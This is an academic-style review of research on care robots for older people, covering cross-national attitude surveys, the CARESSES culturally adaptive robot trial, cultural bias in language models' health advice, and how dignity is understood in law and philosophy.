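The three samples differ in who took part and how they were recruited, as well as in nationality. Care professionals made up 60% of the Japanese respondents and 37% of the Finnish ones, while older people made up 33% and 59% respectively. Some of the apparent difference between Japan and Finland may therefore come from this mix of respondents. In Japan, home-care staff in a single prefecture handed the survey forms to their clients and the clients' families. The Irish team reached older people through a charity's membership list, and the Finnish team surveyed one largely rural region and an island.

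In the European Union's 2017 Eurobarometer survey, 23% of Finns had a negative view of robots and artificial intelligence, but less than two years later Suwa and colleagues found a negative impression of robots in 46% of their Finnish respondents. The Eurobarometer also found almost no difference between Finland and Ireland, where 25% and 26% said they would be comfortable with a robot providing services and company when they were old or infirm. Across the EU, that share ranged from 11% in Portugal to 45% in Poland, so "European values" would be a poor label for any setting on the robot.

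People within each country also disagree a lot. Ide, Suwa and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a model to explain users' ethical perceptions*, used the same survey to study eleven items on privacy and taking part in research. One item was whether a robot may take identifiable photos or videos with the user's permission. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 4 (agree), the average was 2.67 in Japan and 2.34 in Ireland. The standard deviation was about 1 in both countries, so a robot that assumed its Japanese owner was happy to be filmed would often be wrong. By a rough calculation from these figures, a randomly chosen Japanese respondent would be more permissive than a randomly chosen Irish one about 59 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

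Ide and colleagues also found that a single statistical model described the answers in all three countries, though it fitted the Irish data poorly. In each country, answers about recording people, using their data for care, reusing the data, and joining in research formed four related groups. People in the three countries therefore organise these concerns in similar ways, but they may still reach different conclusions. The team warns developers against interpreting the model to suit themselves, because it describes average tendencies and real decisions depend on the person and the family.

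Surveys within single countries suggest that acceptance of a care robot depends strongly on its task. In *Robotic Technology in the Care of Older Persons*, Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed a representative sample of Swiss adults from three language regions by telephone about several robotic functions. *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* notes that the Swiss accepted robots that assist more readily than robots that keep people company. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (2026), an online survey of 235 adults, mostly from the Lisbon area, also found that acceptance depended strongly on the task. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* reports that people who already depend on care are less averse to care robots than others are, so surveys of mostly healthy adults may overstate how averse care-dependent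 people are.

### Is Japanese culture friendly to robots?

Japan is the usual example of a country whose culture prepares people for care robots, and some of the evidence supports this. About 61% of the Japanese respondents in Suwa and colleagues' survey knew robots from news, anime, manga and other media, and a quarter had used an animal-shaped, humanoid or cleaning robot. *Care Personnel's Attitudes and Fears Toward Care Robots in Elderly Care* (Coco, Kangasniemi and Rantanen, 2018) compared elderly-care staff in Finland and Japan. The Finnish staff were more afraid that robots would make care inhuman and leave old people lonely. This finding is about fears, and it comes from a convenience sample. All 15 studies of nursing staff reviewed in *Nursing Staff’s Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also used convenience samples.

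Drawing on anthropological research, Ide and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that Japan's culture is robot-friendly largely because society has worked to make it so. They say that government, industry and universities have promoted robots and that marketing has created demand for them. The government certainly did a lot to promote care robots. It named priority areas for them in 2012 and began paying care institutions a subsidy of 100,000 yen per device in 2015. In 2018 it raised the subsidy to 300,000 yen, and the health ministry set up an office to develop and promote care robots.

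Older data also count against the idea that Japanese people simply love robots. Nomura's *General Republics’ Opinions on Robot Ethics* reports a survey of 100 people each in Japan, the United States, Germany and France, conducted in January and February 2013. Respondents answered three open questions about what came to mind on hearing "robots" and "ethics" together, what ethical problems would arise if robots became widespread, and how to solve them. In Japan, 52 people mentioned restrictions on what robots can do, or on where and how people may use them, compared with 43 each in the United States and Germany and 30 in France. Only 6 Japanese respondents named no ethical problem, compared with 27 Germans.

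Nomura asked about robots in general, including military ones, and 100 people from an online panel cannot represent a country. People can also like robots and still want strict rules for them. Still, a designer who relaxed a robot's limits in Japan because of the country's reputation for liking robots would be going against what these respondents asked for.

The policy explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody in these studies compared attitudes before and after the subsidies. Popular robots may have made the subsidies easier to sell in the first place. Ireland is a problem for both accounts. It had neither Japan's robot cartoons nor its long promotion campaign, yet its respondents were almost as willing to use a care robot as the Japanese. (Ide and colleagues mention media coverage of two Irish humanoids, Stevie and Mylo, which may have raised expectations.)

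If policy and publicity do shape attitudes, a robot's national setting would also go out of date. Turja and colleagues, cited by Ide and colleagues, found that Finnish care workers' expectations of care robots became more positive between 2016 and 2020. A robot delivered in 2016 with "Finnish caution" built in would no longer have matched the attitudes of the staff around it by 2020.

### Family duty in Israel

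The strongest rejection of care robots in this literature comes from 20 Muslim men and women in northern Israel who were looking after a parent. AboJabel and Abo-Rass (2025) interviewed them in August and September 2023 for *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*. They read about Dahlia, a 70-year-old widow whose three children use a robot to help with housework, medication reminders, entertainment and fetching things. They then discussed what the robot would mean for the family and whether they would use one themselves.

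Eighteen of the 20 strongly opposed the robot, some even for a few hours a day. Their main reason was that children owe care to the parents who raised them, and several saw the robot as a way for Dahlia's children to avoid that duty. Some thought a nursing home would be better because she would at least have people to talk to. The two who were open to a robot wanted it to do physical work while the children kept visiting. One said it could cook as long as the children came and ate with their mother.

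This is a moral view, not a design preference, but it is mainly about what children should do for their parents. No reminder schedule or privacy setting would satisfy someone who thinks that the robot's presence excuses the family from providing care. Most of the interviewees had also never heard of robots for old people. AboJabel and Abo-Rass did not interview the parents, who might have preferred a machine to a daughter for some tasks, such as bathing.

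In an earlier study, AboJabel and Liat Ayalon surveyed a representative sample of Israeli Jews. People with a more collectivist outlook, who give more weight to the group's ties and duties, had more negative attitudes to care robots and to families who used them. The two studies used different methods, so we can't use them to measure how far Arabs and Jews in Israel differ. But they show that people under the same government and laws disagree about whether a robot belongs in a parent's home at all, and a robot that looked up only its country would not detect that disagreement.

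Collectivism is a poor label for whole countries. AboJabel and Abo-Rass count East Asian societies as collectivist but report that family carers there are generally open to robots. They also note that earlier researchers attributed the difference between Japan and Europe to culture without explaining how culture produced it.

### Roles in France, the Netherlands and Britain

In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) asked more directly how a robot should behave. With partners in a European robotics project, they ran 21 focus groups with a total of 123 older people, family carers and paid carers in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The groups discussed four stories in which an older person and someone else disagree about the robot.

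In one story, Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. After he lay on the floor for several hours, his daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them to every fall. They also want it to block the poker sites he visits through its screen. Louis refuses both. In another story, a robot will not help Nina until she says please.

Participants usually gave the older person's choice priority over other values, and many disliked the idea of a robot changing an adult's behaviour. The main exception was serious danger. Most participants in every group felt that the robot should summon help after a fall whatever Louis wanted, though he might choose whom it called and, within limits, how soon. A Dutch care worker proposed an alarm if he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. An older person in a British group similarly suggested an alert only if he stayed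 down.

The differences Draper and Sorell report are between roles. Older people looked for compromises and tended to let Louis have the last word if none worked. Family carers relied on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers negotiated and conceded less. One would have told Louis that they could no longer support him at home without the alerts. A hospital that asked only its nurses how a robot should behave might therefore get a stricter robot than its patients would choose.

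Nationality may still have made a difference. Draper and Sorell sorted the discussions by role, so they could have missed a national pattern, and they wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between values they had already chosen. But people in three countries did deal with the same conflicts in similar ways once they had the details. They also had time to talk, unlike people filling in a questionnaire.

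### Why the Moral Machine is a poor model for care

The best-known evidence for national moralities comes from the Moral Machine project's survey on self-driving cars, published in 2018. Maxmen's *Self-driving car dilemmas reveal that moral choices are not universal* describes it as the largest survey of machine ethics so far, with 2.3 million participants. Answers varied by country. For example, jaywalkers got less mercy from participants in richer countries, where institutions are strong, than from participants elsewhere. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded that "there are no universal rules".

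This goes too far even for cars, because disagreement alone doesn't show that no rule is right for everyone. The results apply especially poorly to care because the dilemmas leave out most of what a carer works with. The car must choose instantly between two groups of strangers, and every option kills somebody. A care robot usually knows the person, can ask a question, and can try again in half an hour. It also faces uncertainty that the car dilemmas remove, since nobody can tell it for certain, when Louis is on the floor, that he will get up in five minutes.

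The car dilemmas also give the people at risk no say. In care, the person affected is normally present and will still be there the next day, so persuasion, compromise and advance agreements are all possible. The focus groups suggested these solutions, which a forced choice between two crashes doesn't allow.

### Annie's medicine: choosing rules by survey

A more promising method is to ask people about specific actions in a specific care situation. Two researchers tried this in work published in 2020, taking the role of developers who need rules for a hypothetical robot. They argued that rules from general ethical theories are too vague to program, while a system trained on examples can pick up biases and is hard to inspect. Rules drawn from a survey are concrete, and anyone can read and challenge them. The researchers also thought this method resembles how human norms emerge, as groups settle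 on trade-offs that most members accept.

Their patient, Annie, does not want to take her medicine as prescribed. Without it she will develop an episode of one of eight non-fatal conditions, which respondents read about in plain language. The researchers chose conditions with a wide range of disability weights, from 0.003 to 0.778, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to full health and 1 to death. The conditions included severe neck pain, severe depression and acute schizophrenia.

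Respondents judged 12 things the robot could do. Six concerned Annie's privacy and ranged from taking no action, through recording her refusal, to informing a trusted person or the doctor. The other six concerned her autonomy and ranged from accepting the refusal or repeating the request to limiting her movements or physically restraining her. A total of 304 people completed the questionnaire on a paid online platform. The researchers removed those who failed control questions, seemed to be outside the United States or shared an internet address, which left 223 people. Their median age was 34, and few worked in health care.

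First, respondents ranked each set of six actions by how badly it violated Annie's privacy or autonomy. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is based on the total of the ranks each action receives. W is 1 if everybody ranks the actions in the same order, which puts the totals as far apart as possible, and 0 if the different orders cancel out and the totals are equal. It is calculated as W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where m is the number of respondents, n is the number of actions, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each action's total and the average total. With as many as 223 respondents, W is almost the same as the average correlation between two people's rankings.

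People agreed moderately on what takes away someone's autonomy (W = 0.64) but much less on what invades privacy (W = 0.37). All of them appeared to live in one country.

Next, respondents marked which actions were permissible for each condition. In about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than 75% agreed on whether the action was permissible. Agreement did not improve when the researchers took into account how invasive each person had ranked the actions, so the remaining disagreement seems to be about how much intrusion Annie's health justifies.

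The researchers drew five rules from the areas of agreement:

1. The robot should always repeat the request to take the medicine.
2. It should never restrain a patient.
3. If the refusal would lead to acute schizophrenia, it should always take some action.
4. If the condition is severe, it should record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both.
5. If the condition is less severe, it should never constrain the patient's autonomy.

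These rules are much closer to something an engineer can use than "respect autonomy" is, but they have gaps. The fourth rule is based on answers about the three most severe conditions and the fifth on answers about the four least severe, so neither covers the one condition in between. Respondents also split over the cases where a developer most needs help: minor breaches of privacy for mild conditions and limits on Annie's freedom for the most serious ones.

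The first rule sets no limit on how many times a robot may repeat a request. Questionnaire respondents did not think that asking again violated autonomy, but some of Draper and Sorell's participants worried that a tireless robot could wear a person down until she complied. This disagreement may have little to do with differences between Americans and Europeans, because it is easy to approve of repeating a request on a questionnaire if one imagines it happening only once.

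The researchers expect people to agree more about a real robot in a known setting, because respondents to a hypothetical case fill in missing details differently. This seems likely for some of the disagreements. Annie's story, for instance, gives no reason for her refusal, so a respondent who imagines unbearable side effects will judge differently from one who imagines forgetfulness.

### From what people accept to what is right

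Even unanimous agreement among respondents would not make the second rule right. If 90% of them had approved of restraining Annie, a developer should still not have built a robot that restrains her. Respondents presumably rejected restraint because it is frightening, dangerous and degrading, and those reasons would have held however they had answered.

The fourth rule is more troubling because it waives Annie's confidentiality for her. Her refusal of medicine is private health information, and 223 strangers can't give up her claim to keep it private. If she understands what she is refusing, she may be entitled to refuse without the robot telling a friend. If she doesn't, there is a good case for calling the doctor, but that case depends on her condition and not on the poll. The story doesn't say whether she understands, so the respondents could not take it into account.

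Surveys should count for more when several answers would be morally acceptable. If most users want a robot to wait twenty minutes before a second reminder, that is a sensible default, provided that Annie can change it. National averages could likewise be used as a first guess for the robot to correct, which is roughly the idea behind the CARESSES trial of culturally adapted robots.

A survey can also expose a mistake in a rule drawn from another source. If ethicists recommend that a robot report every fall and nine out of ten older people say they would switch the robot off, the rule will protect hardly anyone. The ethicists may also have overlooked how it feels to have family rush over every week for a fall you could have handled alone.

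## Robots that adapt to a patient's culture

CARESSES (Culture-Aware Robots and Environmental Sensor Systems for Elderly Support) is one of the largest attempts to build a robot that starts with cultural assumptions about a person and then corrects them. The project began in 2017 with support from the European Commission and Japan's communications ministry, and it used Pepper, a talking humanoid about 1.2 metres tall.

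The idea of cultural competence comes from nursing, where it means giving effective care that takes account of a patient's beliefs, habits and needs. In *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) argue that engineers had worked on "what to do" and neglected "how" to do it. A robot that fetches a glass of water may still stand too close, or use the patient's first name when they expect a title. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which American and Chinese participants trusted a robot more when it followed the norms of their own culture.

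### How the robot forms and revises its guesses

A resident first says which culture she mainly identifies with. Her answer selects a cultural knowledge base, a store of habits and preferences assumed to be likely for people of that culture. The team wrote one each for English, Indian and Japanese residents. They started from Geert Hofstede's country scores, which rate nations from 0 to 100 on six scales, such as individualism, and added more specific knowledge from specialists in cross-cultural nursing.

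*Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*, by Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, divides a robot's knowledge into three layers: general concepts, statistics about those concepts for a given culture, and what the individual has said. The third layer is nearly empty at first, so the robot relies on the second. With an English resident, it might wave and offer to talk about football or Hollywood films.

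The robot then revises its guesses based on the resident's answers. *The CARESSES study protocol* (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that guesses an American likes baseball. If he says he dislikes it and prefers rugby, the robot becomes more likely to bring up rugby in later conversations.

A robot can also use one answer to update related guesses through a Bayesian network, which links concepts by probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of English residents are interested in Japanese culture, and that 60% of those people like sumo wrestling, compared with 5% of everyone else. If a woman says she likes sumo, the probability that she is interested in Japanese culture rises from 0.10 to (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57. If 70% of interested people and 10% of others enjoy Japanese films, the estimated probability that she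 would enjoy one rises from 0.16 to 0.44 without anyone asking her about films.

This can spare a frail person a long questionnaire, but it also spreads mistakes. If she said yes to sumo only to be polite, the robot may then suggest a samurai film that she has to turn down.

### The 2019 trial

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the system in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Staff nominated 134 residents. After screening, refusals and withdrawals, 33 people completed the trial: 15 who identified as English, 15 as Indian and 3 as Japanese. The team had hoped for 15 in each group.

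The researchers randomly assigned residents to three groups. One group received the full CARESSES robot. Another received a robot with a generic, more limited knowledge base. This robot did not start with the resident's culture or carry answers over to related topics, so it might greet an English resident with a bow and ask about sumo or Bollywood. Both robots adjusted to the resident's stated preferences in the second week, and residents did not know which version they had. The third group received usual care and no robot.

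Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. They could chat with it, play games, listen to music, watch videos or call relatives. Researchers watched from nearby by audio and video link. The robot stayed in one place for safety.

| Group | People | Emotional wellbeing, before and after (0–100, higher is better) | Loneliness, before and after (8–32, higher is worse) |
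|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARESSES robot | 12 | 83.0 → 89.3 | 14.9 → 14.3 |
| Less culturally informed robot | 11 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 18.8 → 17.2 |
| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 → 67.6 | 15.7 → 16.5 |

Emotional wellbeing differed significantly between people with the full robot and those receiving usual care (p = .019), but loneliness did not change significantly. Most of the difference in wellbeing came from a 15-point fall among the ten people without a robot, some of whom may have been disappointed to see neighbours get one. The researchers compared these two groups on twelve outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and the robot had no effect, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one outcome would reach p = .019 or lower.

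Only the comparison between the two robots can show whether cultural adaptation helps, because residents may have done better than under usual care simply because they enjoyed having a robot. That comparison found no significant difference. The full robot came closest to a significant advantage on how far emotional problems limited people's usual activities (p = .066). Papadopoulos and colleagues also give p = .065 for overall mental health, but they attribute this figure to the comparison between the robots in their text and to the comparison with usual care in their results table. They report no test between the robots for emotional wellbeing, the only outcome on which the full robot significantly beat usual care.

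Residents also rated how culturally competent their robot seemed. After two weeks, the full robot averaged 22.4 out of 28 and the comparison robot 21.3, a small difference that the researchers did not test for significance. With 23 people using robots, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. But even a clear advantage for the full robot would have been hard to interpret, because the comparison robot was liable to make poor guesses. A stricter test would have used a comparison robot that made no cultural guesses and simply asked each resident what she liked to talk about.

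### The war as a topic of conversation

The English knowledge base listed the Second World War among the topics likely to appeal. An entry like this can lead a robot to raise the war with a British man because of his nationality. The English residents in the trial were 84 years old on average, so many had been small children during the war. Some may love talking about it, but a man who lost his father in the war has to hear the question before he can tell the robot to drop the subject.

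Critics say such robots stereotype patients by treating each one as a specimen of a group. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri, in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, object more broadly to equating culture with nationality, as most roboticists do. This ignores subcultures, hides differences within a culture, and leaves out refugees and stateless people. They propose treating culture as something that emerges as people interact, and conclude that nobody can explicitly program cultural behaviour into a robot.

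The CARESSES team replies that the robot uses culture only as a starting guess. It is supposed to allow for how general characteristics vary between individuals, and to accept a person's corrections. The trial also used the culture residents said they identified with rather than their citizenship, which answers part of the objection about nationality. Any robot needs some starting assumptions, and a designer who leaves out cultural knowledge will probably build in the habits of their own country.

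I think the reply works for football but not for the war. A wrong guess about football only bores the resident briefly before their answer corrects it, but a wrong guess about the war can hurt them before they can correct it. The robot should therefore wait for the resident to mention the war first, however popular the topic is among English people on average.

The reply also assumes that people will correct the robot. Some residents will be too polite, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to. The trial excluded people with more than mild cognitive impairment. The system also uses cultural knowledge to decide what to ask about, so a retired bus driver from Leeds who loves Carnatic music may never get the chance to say so if the robot keeps offering him football and Hollywood.

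One of the project's scenarios has a similar difficulty. Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot, has lived in Britain since she was 20. The robot asks whether she would like it to call her "Kyria Maria", a respectful Greek form of address, and she is pleased. Asking is a good way to use a cultural guess, because she can say no. But the robot has already hugged her without asking. In the script she smiles and hugs it back, though after 55 years in Britain she might have preferred a handshake.

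### The designers' own assumptions

Casey Bennett, Hee Rin Lee and Selma Šabanović, a robotics researcher at Indiana University, argued in 2014 that designers should examine the cultural assumptions they bring to their work. Designers who think of culture only as something users have are likely to mistake their own habits for neutral engineering. Cross argues in *Culture shock in the robot age* that a robot can respond to cultural norms only as well as its creators understand other people's cultures. The research available to designers also draws disproportionately on participants from Japan and the United States, according to a review of 50 studies of culture and human-robot interaction by Cross and two colleagues.

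In CARESSES, such an examination could start with the notes to the scenarios. When an English woman with diabetes says it is time for her tablets, one note attributes the remark to the UK's "pragmatic orientation". People with diabetes have to take their tablets on time in every country, so her nationality doesn't explain the remark. A designer who looks for culture in every exchange will attribute to it things that illness or personality explains better.

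A less visible assumption is that the resident's own answer, but not her son's opinion, overrides the cultural guess in all three knowledge bases. The team did not adapt this rule to any culture. It is surely right for topics of conversation, but it is a moral view, and families who expect to make decisions together might not share it when the decision is about her treatment.

### Manners and moral priorities

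A robot's manners are how it greets, addresses and approaches someone, while its moral priorities determine what it does when values conflict, such as whether it tells a daughter about a fall that her father wants to keep secret. CARESSES adapted the robot's manners. In the English scenario, when Mrs Smith confirms that she takes tablets for diabetes, the robot asks whether she wants reminders, and she chooses the times herself. Her culture does not affect whether the robot would accept a refusal.

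The project had planned for the robot to give medication reminders, but Papadopoulos and colleagues left them out of the trial because of ethical concerns. The robot never had to choose between a resident's health and her wish to be left alone, so the results are no evidence that it should press an Indian resident harder than an English one.

Some manners have moral weight, however. Bruno and colleagues begin by asking whether a robot should encourage physical contact and whether any part of the house is off-limits, which are partly questions of consent and privacy. In the Japanese scenario, the robot avoids direct questions. It mentions that Mrs Yamada could try a video call, then watches her face, and she smiles. This indirectness is considerate when only a video call is at stake. A smile would not be enough for the robot to send her medical record to her son. It would have to ask her plainly,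 even if the question seemed rude.

Cultural guesses are therefore safest where a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. For touch, disclosure and treatment, the robot or a member of staff should ask the person first, though culture can still affect how they ask.

### Cultural bias in language models

The CARESSES designers wrote down their cultural assumptions, so if talk of the war upsets residents, someone can find the entry and delete it. Language models, which now produce much of the conversation in talking devices, learn cultural assumptions from their training text and don't store them as entries that someone can delete. *Enhancing LLM-Based Human-Robot Interaction with Nuances for Diversity Awareness* (2024) describes a design that combines the two approaches. A knowledge base guides the conversation, and a language model writes the sentences using a prompt with details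 about the user. According to *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026), other researchers are putting smart speakers with built-in language models into the flats of older people in an assisted living community.

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up a person's culture from conversation and use it in health advice. They created 60 fictional users, ten for each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. To avoid treating everyone in a culture alike, they randomly chose which of its values each user held. Each norm depended on one or more values. In the Afghan profile, for example, hesitating to ask questions was linked to respect for authority and politeness. Users who held both values followed the norm, those who held neither avoided it, and those who held only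 one were neutral.

Each user had 18 earlier conversations that hinted at these norms without naming a country. The researchers then asked five models 52 real questions from health forums on behalf of each user, and checked whether the answers suited that user's norms. When the models had access to the conversations, they met between 20% and 29% of the requirements. GPT-5.2 accommodated 6.5% of the norms that users followed and 51.7% of those they avoided.

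GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% on the second measure even with no information about the user, so most of its success there came from giving the answer it would have given anyone rather than from skill at resisting stereotypes. When the researchers told it each user's norms outright, it still accommodated only 22.2% of the norms that users followed, so failing to notice hints is only part of the problem.

These scores are rough. GPT-5.2 also wrote the checklists and marked the answers, and it agreed with one human annotator on only 64% of a sample and with another on 62%. More importantly, accommodating a norm is not always good care. If a patient hesitates to ask questions, a good nurse may respect that by volunteering information, but shouldn't assume from the silence that the patient has understood.

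Language models also give advice about moral priorities, something CARESSES largely avoided. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. One dilemma was about questioning a doctor and another about the stigma of mental illness. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with World Values Survey answers from the same countries.

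On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan it was −0.43, so the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese survey answers suggest, which looks like an old stereotype. When the user wrote in the local language instead of English, Claude's advice became more collectivist, while Gemini's became more individualist. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) also reports that models give culturally different answers to the same general request for advice in different languages. A bilingual patient could therefore get different guidance depending on which language she uses.

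The size of the individualist gap is uncertain because the survey had no questions about these dilemmas. The benchmark for questioning a doctor, for instance, was a general question about authority. A gap is also not necessarily a mistake, since a Nigerian patient may want more independence than the average Nigerian. But it is troubling that no patient, hospital or parliament chose this default.

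Information about a patient's culture can also make a model's medical answers less accurate. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) added cultural details to 150 medical exam questions. Some versions gave the patient an identity, such as a Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city, some added a situation, such as symptoms that began during evening prayer at a mosque, and some did both. The cultural details also covered Indigenous Canadian and Southeast Asian patients. With the originals and a neutral control, there were 1,650 questions, and a clinician confirmed that the added details did not change the right answers.

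When the models answered without explaining, cultural details about the patient's identity and situation together lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to an average of 86.4%, or about nine more wrong answers in 150. A neutral sentence about arriving with a relative and showing identification lowered its score by only two points. When GPT-5.2 had to explain its answers briefly, the cultural details lowered its score by 2.7 points. In some of the wrong answers, models assumed that a disease was common in the patient's group or guessed at the patient's diet, and overlooked the symptoms.

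Companies have released newer models since these tests, so the exact figures may be out of date. But the two health studies point to a difficulty that better scores on them would not remove. A care robot should use information about a patient's culture when it decides how to talk to her, and mostly ignore it when it judges her chest pain. Keeping all cultural information from the part of the system that assesses symptoms would be dangerous, because a diabetic who fasts during Ramadan may need a different medication schedule. It would be safer for the robot to ask her whether she is fasting this month and pass on her answer than to pass on the label "Muslim", from which the model would have to infer it.

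## Turning dignity into design constraints

A robot should treat patients with dignity regardless of what it knows about their culture. *Dignity in the care of older people*, a 2008 review, found that nursing codes agree that nurses must respect patients' dignity but do not spell out what this requires. Nurses can fill that gap with training and tact, but an engineer designing a robot to wash people needs to know specifics, such as whether it may start before the person has answered.

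### Three meanings of dignity

In one sense, dignity is a worth that every human being has and nobody can lose. German speakers call it *Menschenwürde*. Immanuel Kant based it on the human capacity for rational thought, free choice and moral action. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* explains that, on this view, a person's dignity cannot diminish. A man whom staff leave naked in a hospital corridor still has all his dignity, and the staff wrong him by acting as if he didn't.

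In another sense he has clearly lost something. In *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) call it social dignity, which rises or falls with how other people treat a person. They borrow Nora Jacobson's further distinction between a person's self-respect (dignity-of-self) and the respect that others convey through their behaviour (dignity-in-relation). The man in the corridor may lose both, since he feels ashamed and can see that nobody thought him worth a blanket.

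Dignity is also a legal principle. As such it gives somebody a duty, and courts or inspectors can enforce it.

When a robot washes a man under deep sedation, his social dignity is hardly at stake, because he won't feel ashamed and, if the door is shut, nobody will think less of him. The robot should still cover him, because he is worth as much as a patient who would complain. With patients who are awake, protecting social dignity requires attention to the individual. A retired headmistress may hate it when a robot calls her "dear", while the woman in the next room likes it. The law also requires some person or organisation to answer for what the robot does, which in practice means keeping records that an inspector can check.

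### Legal weight in Germany, France and England

Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Article 79 forbids parliament to remove that principle by amendment. The Federal Constitutional Court does not weigh dignity against other interests. In 2006 it struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, because the state would have been using the innocent people on board as mere objects in an operation to save others. By the same reasoning, a public hospital could not defend using a robot that washes patients in a degrading way by showing that it frees nurses to save lives.

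A constitutional principle of dignity that allows no exceptions has to be narrow, or even a rude remark would violate it. It gives a designer a few absolute bans but little guidance on everyday details of care, such as the use of towels. Ordinary German law is more useful for these details. Under the Social Code, for example, long-term care services must accommodate a person's wish for a carer of the same gender where possible.

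French courts have used dignity to overrule the person whose dignity was at stake. In 1995 France's highest administrative court allowed a town to ban a nightclub show in which customers threw a man with dwarfism. He had agreed to it and wanted to keep the job. The court held that dignity is part of the public order that mayors protect, so his consent made no difference.

England has no constitutional clause of this kind. Judges there use dignity mainly when deciding what is best for patients who cannot decide for themselves. According to *Interrogating the limits of precedent autonomy*, they treat the concept as universal but apply it from the patient's point of view. One judge accepted that a person's religion or culture can affect what dignity means for them, and another relied on a patient's known wishes when deciding whether doctors should stop feeding her artificially. A 2014 regulation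 also requires care providers to treat people with dignity and respect, and the Care Quality Commission inspects them for this.

These differences would show in unusual cases. Suppose a competent man wants a lifting robot to carry him through the dining room in his underwear because that is the shortest way to the bath. An English care home would give great weight to his wishes but would also have to consider the other diners. The French reasoning could support a ban even if nobody minded. German law has elements of both, since the court that refuses to balance dignity against other interests relied on it in 2020 to strengthen people's right to decide about their own death. But no court in the three countries is likely to object to a robot that asks before undressing someone, and most of a designer's work consists of cases like that.

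### Does dignity add anything to autonomy?

*Dignity as recognition respect* quotes the bioethicist Ruth Macklin as saying that "dignity is a useless concept" that means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. Her objection has some force in care, where much of what people call dignity consists of asking, waiting and accepting a refusal. If dignity were only that, engineers would do better to drop the vague word and design for consent.

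One reply uses cases in which people consent to something degrading. If dignity were only autonomy, voluntary slavery would not violate it. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* expects only some libertarians to accept that conclusion. The French nightclub case has the same structure but is less convincing, because many non-libertarians think the man should have kept his job.

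The philosopher Suzy Killmister answers Macklin differently, by defining dignity as the capacity to uphold one's own principles. This is more precise than "autonomy". For example, a woman who has always dressed modestly may consent to a bath but be bathed in a way that makes her betray a standard she lives by. However, Killmister's definition excludes anyone who cannot reason about principles. She holds that such people still matter morally, but that "dignity" is the wrong word for their moral status. *Dignity as recognition respect* extends the term to them, using the cases of three gravely ill infants in British hospitals.

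That extension is the most important part of the dispute for care robots. A person with advanced dementia may have no current decision for the robot to respect, and the sedated man has none. Macklin could say that "respect for persons" covers them, which would make the dispute partly about words, but that phrase is as vague as "dignity" and doesn't help the engineer. The design cannot rely on consent alone to protect these patients. Some requirements, such as covering the body, have to hold by default for people who will never ask for them.

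### Whether robot care harms dignity or protects it

The main fears in the Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) are that insensitive use of machines could make old people feel even more like objects that are pushed around without being asked, and that robots could reduce human contact. The commission notes that depriving people of contact can count as a form of abuse.

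Even a routine task can involve a lot of that contact. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, use lifting as their example. Described coarsely, lifting means moving a patient from bed to wheelchair at a safe speed and angle. But during the lift the patient also learns whether she can trust the carer, and the carer makes eye contact and notices how the patient is doing physically and neurologically. A robot could move the patient perfectly without doing any of this.

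Felber and colleagues argue that when adults can no longer wash, dress or use the toilet alone, another person's help can feel like an intrusion, whereas a machine may feel like a tool they are using. They would therefore give these tasks to robots and leave hairdressing, meals and medical examinations to people. They expect that carers would also have more time for conversation and face fewer situations in which the people they wash could sexually harass them. The Bioethics Commission likewise mentions observations that some people would prefer a robot for intimate care.

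This argument is good but has had little testing. It depends on the person experiencing the robot as a tool, so giving a washing robot big eyes and a friendly voice would undermine the case for using it, and designers should probably make it look like an appliance. The argument also applies less to someone who has had the same nurse for ten years and is no longer embarrassed. And residents benefit from the saved time only if the care home lets staff spend it with them instead of cutting staff.

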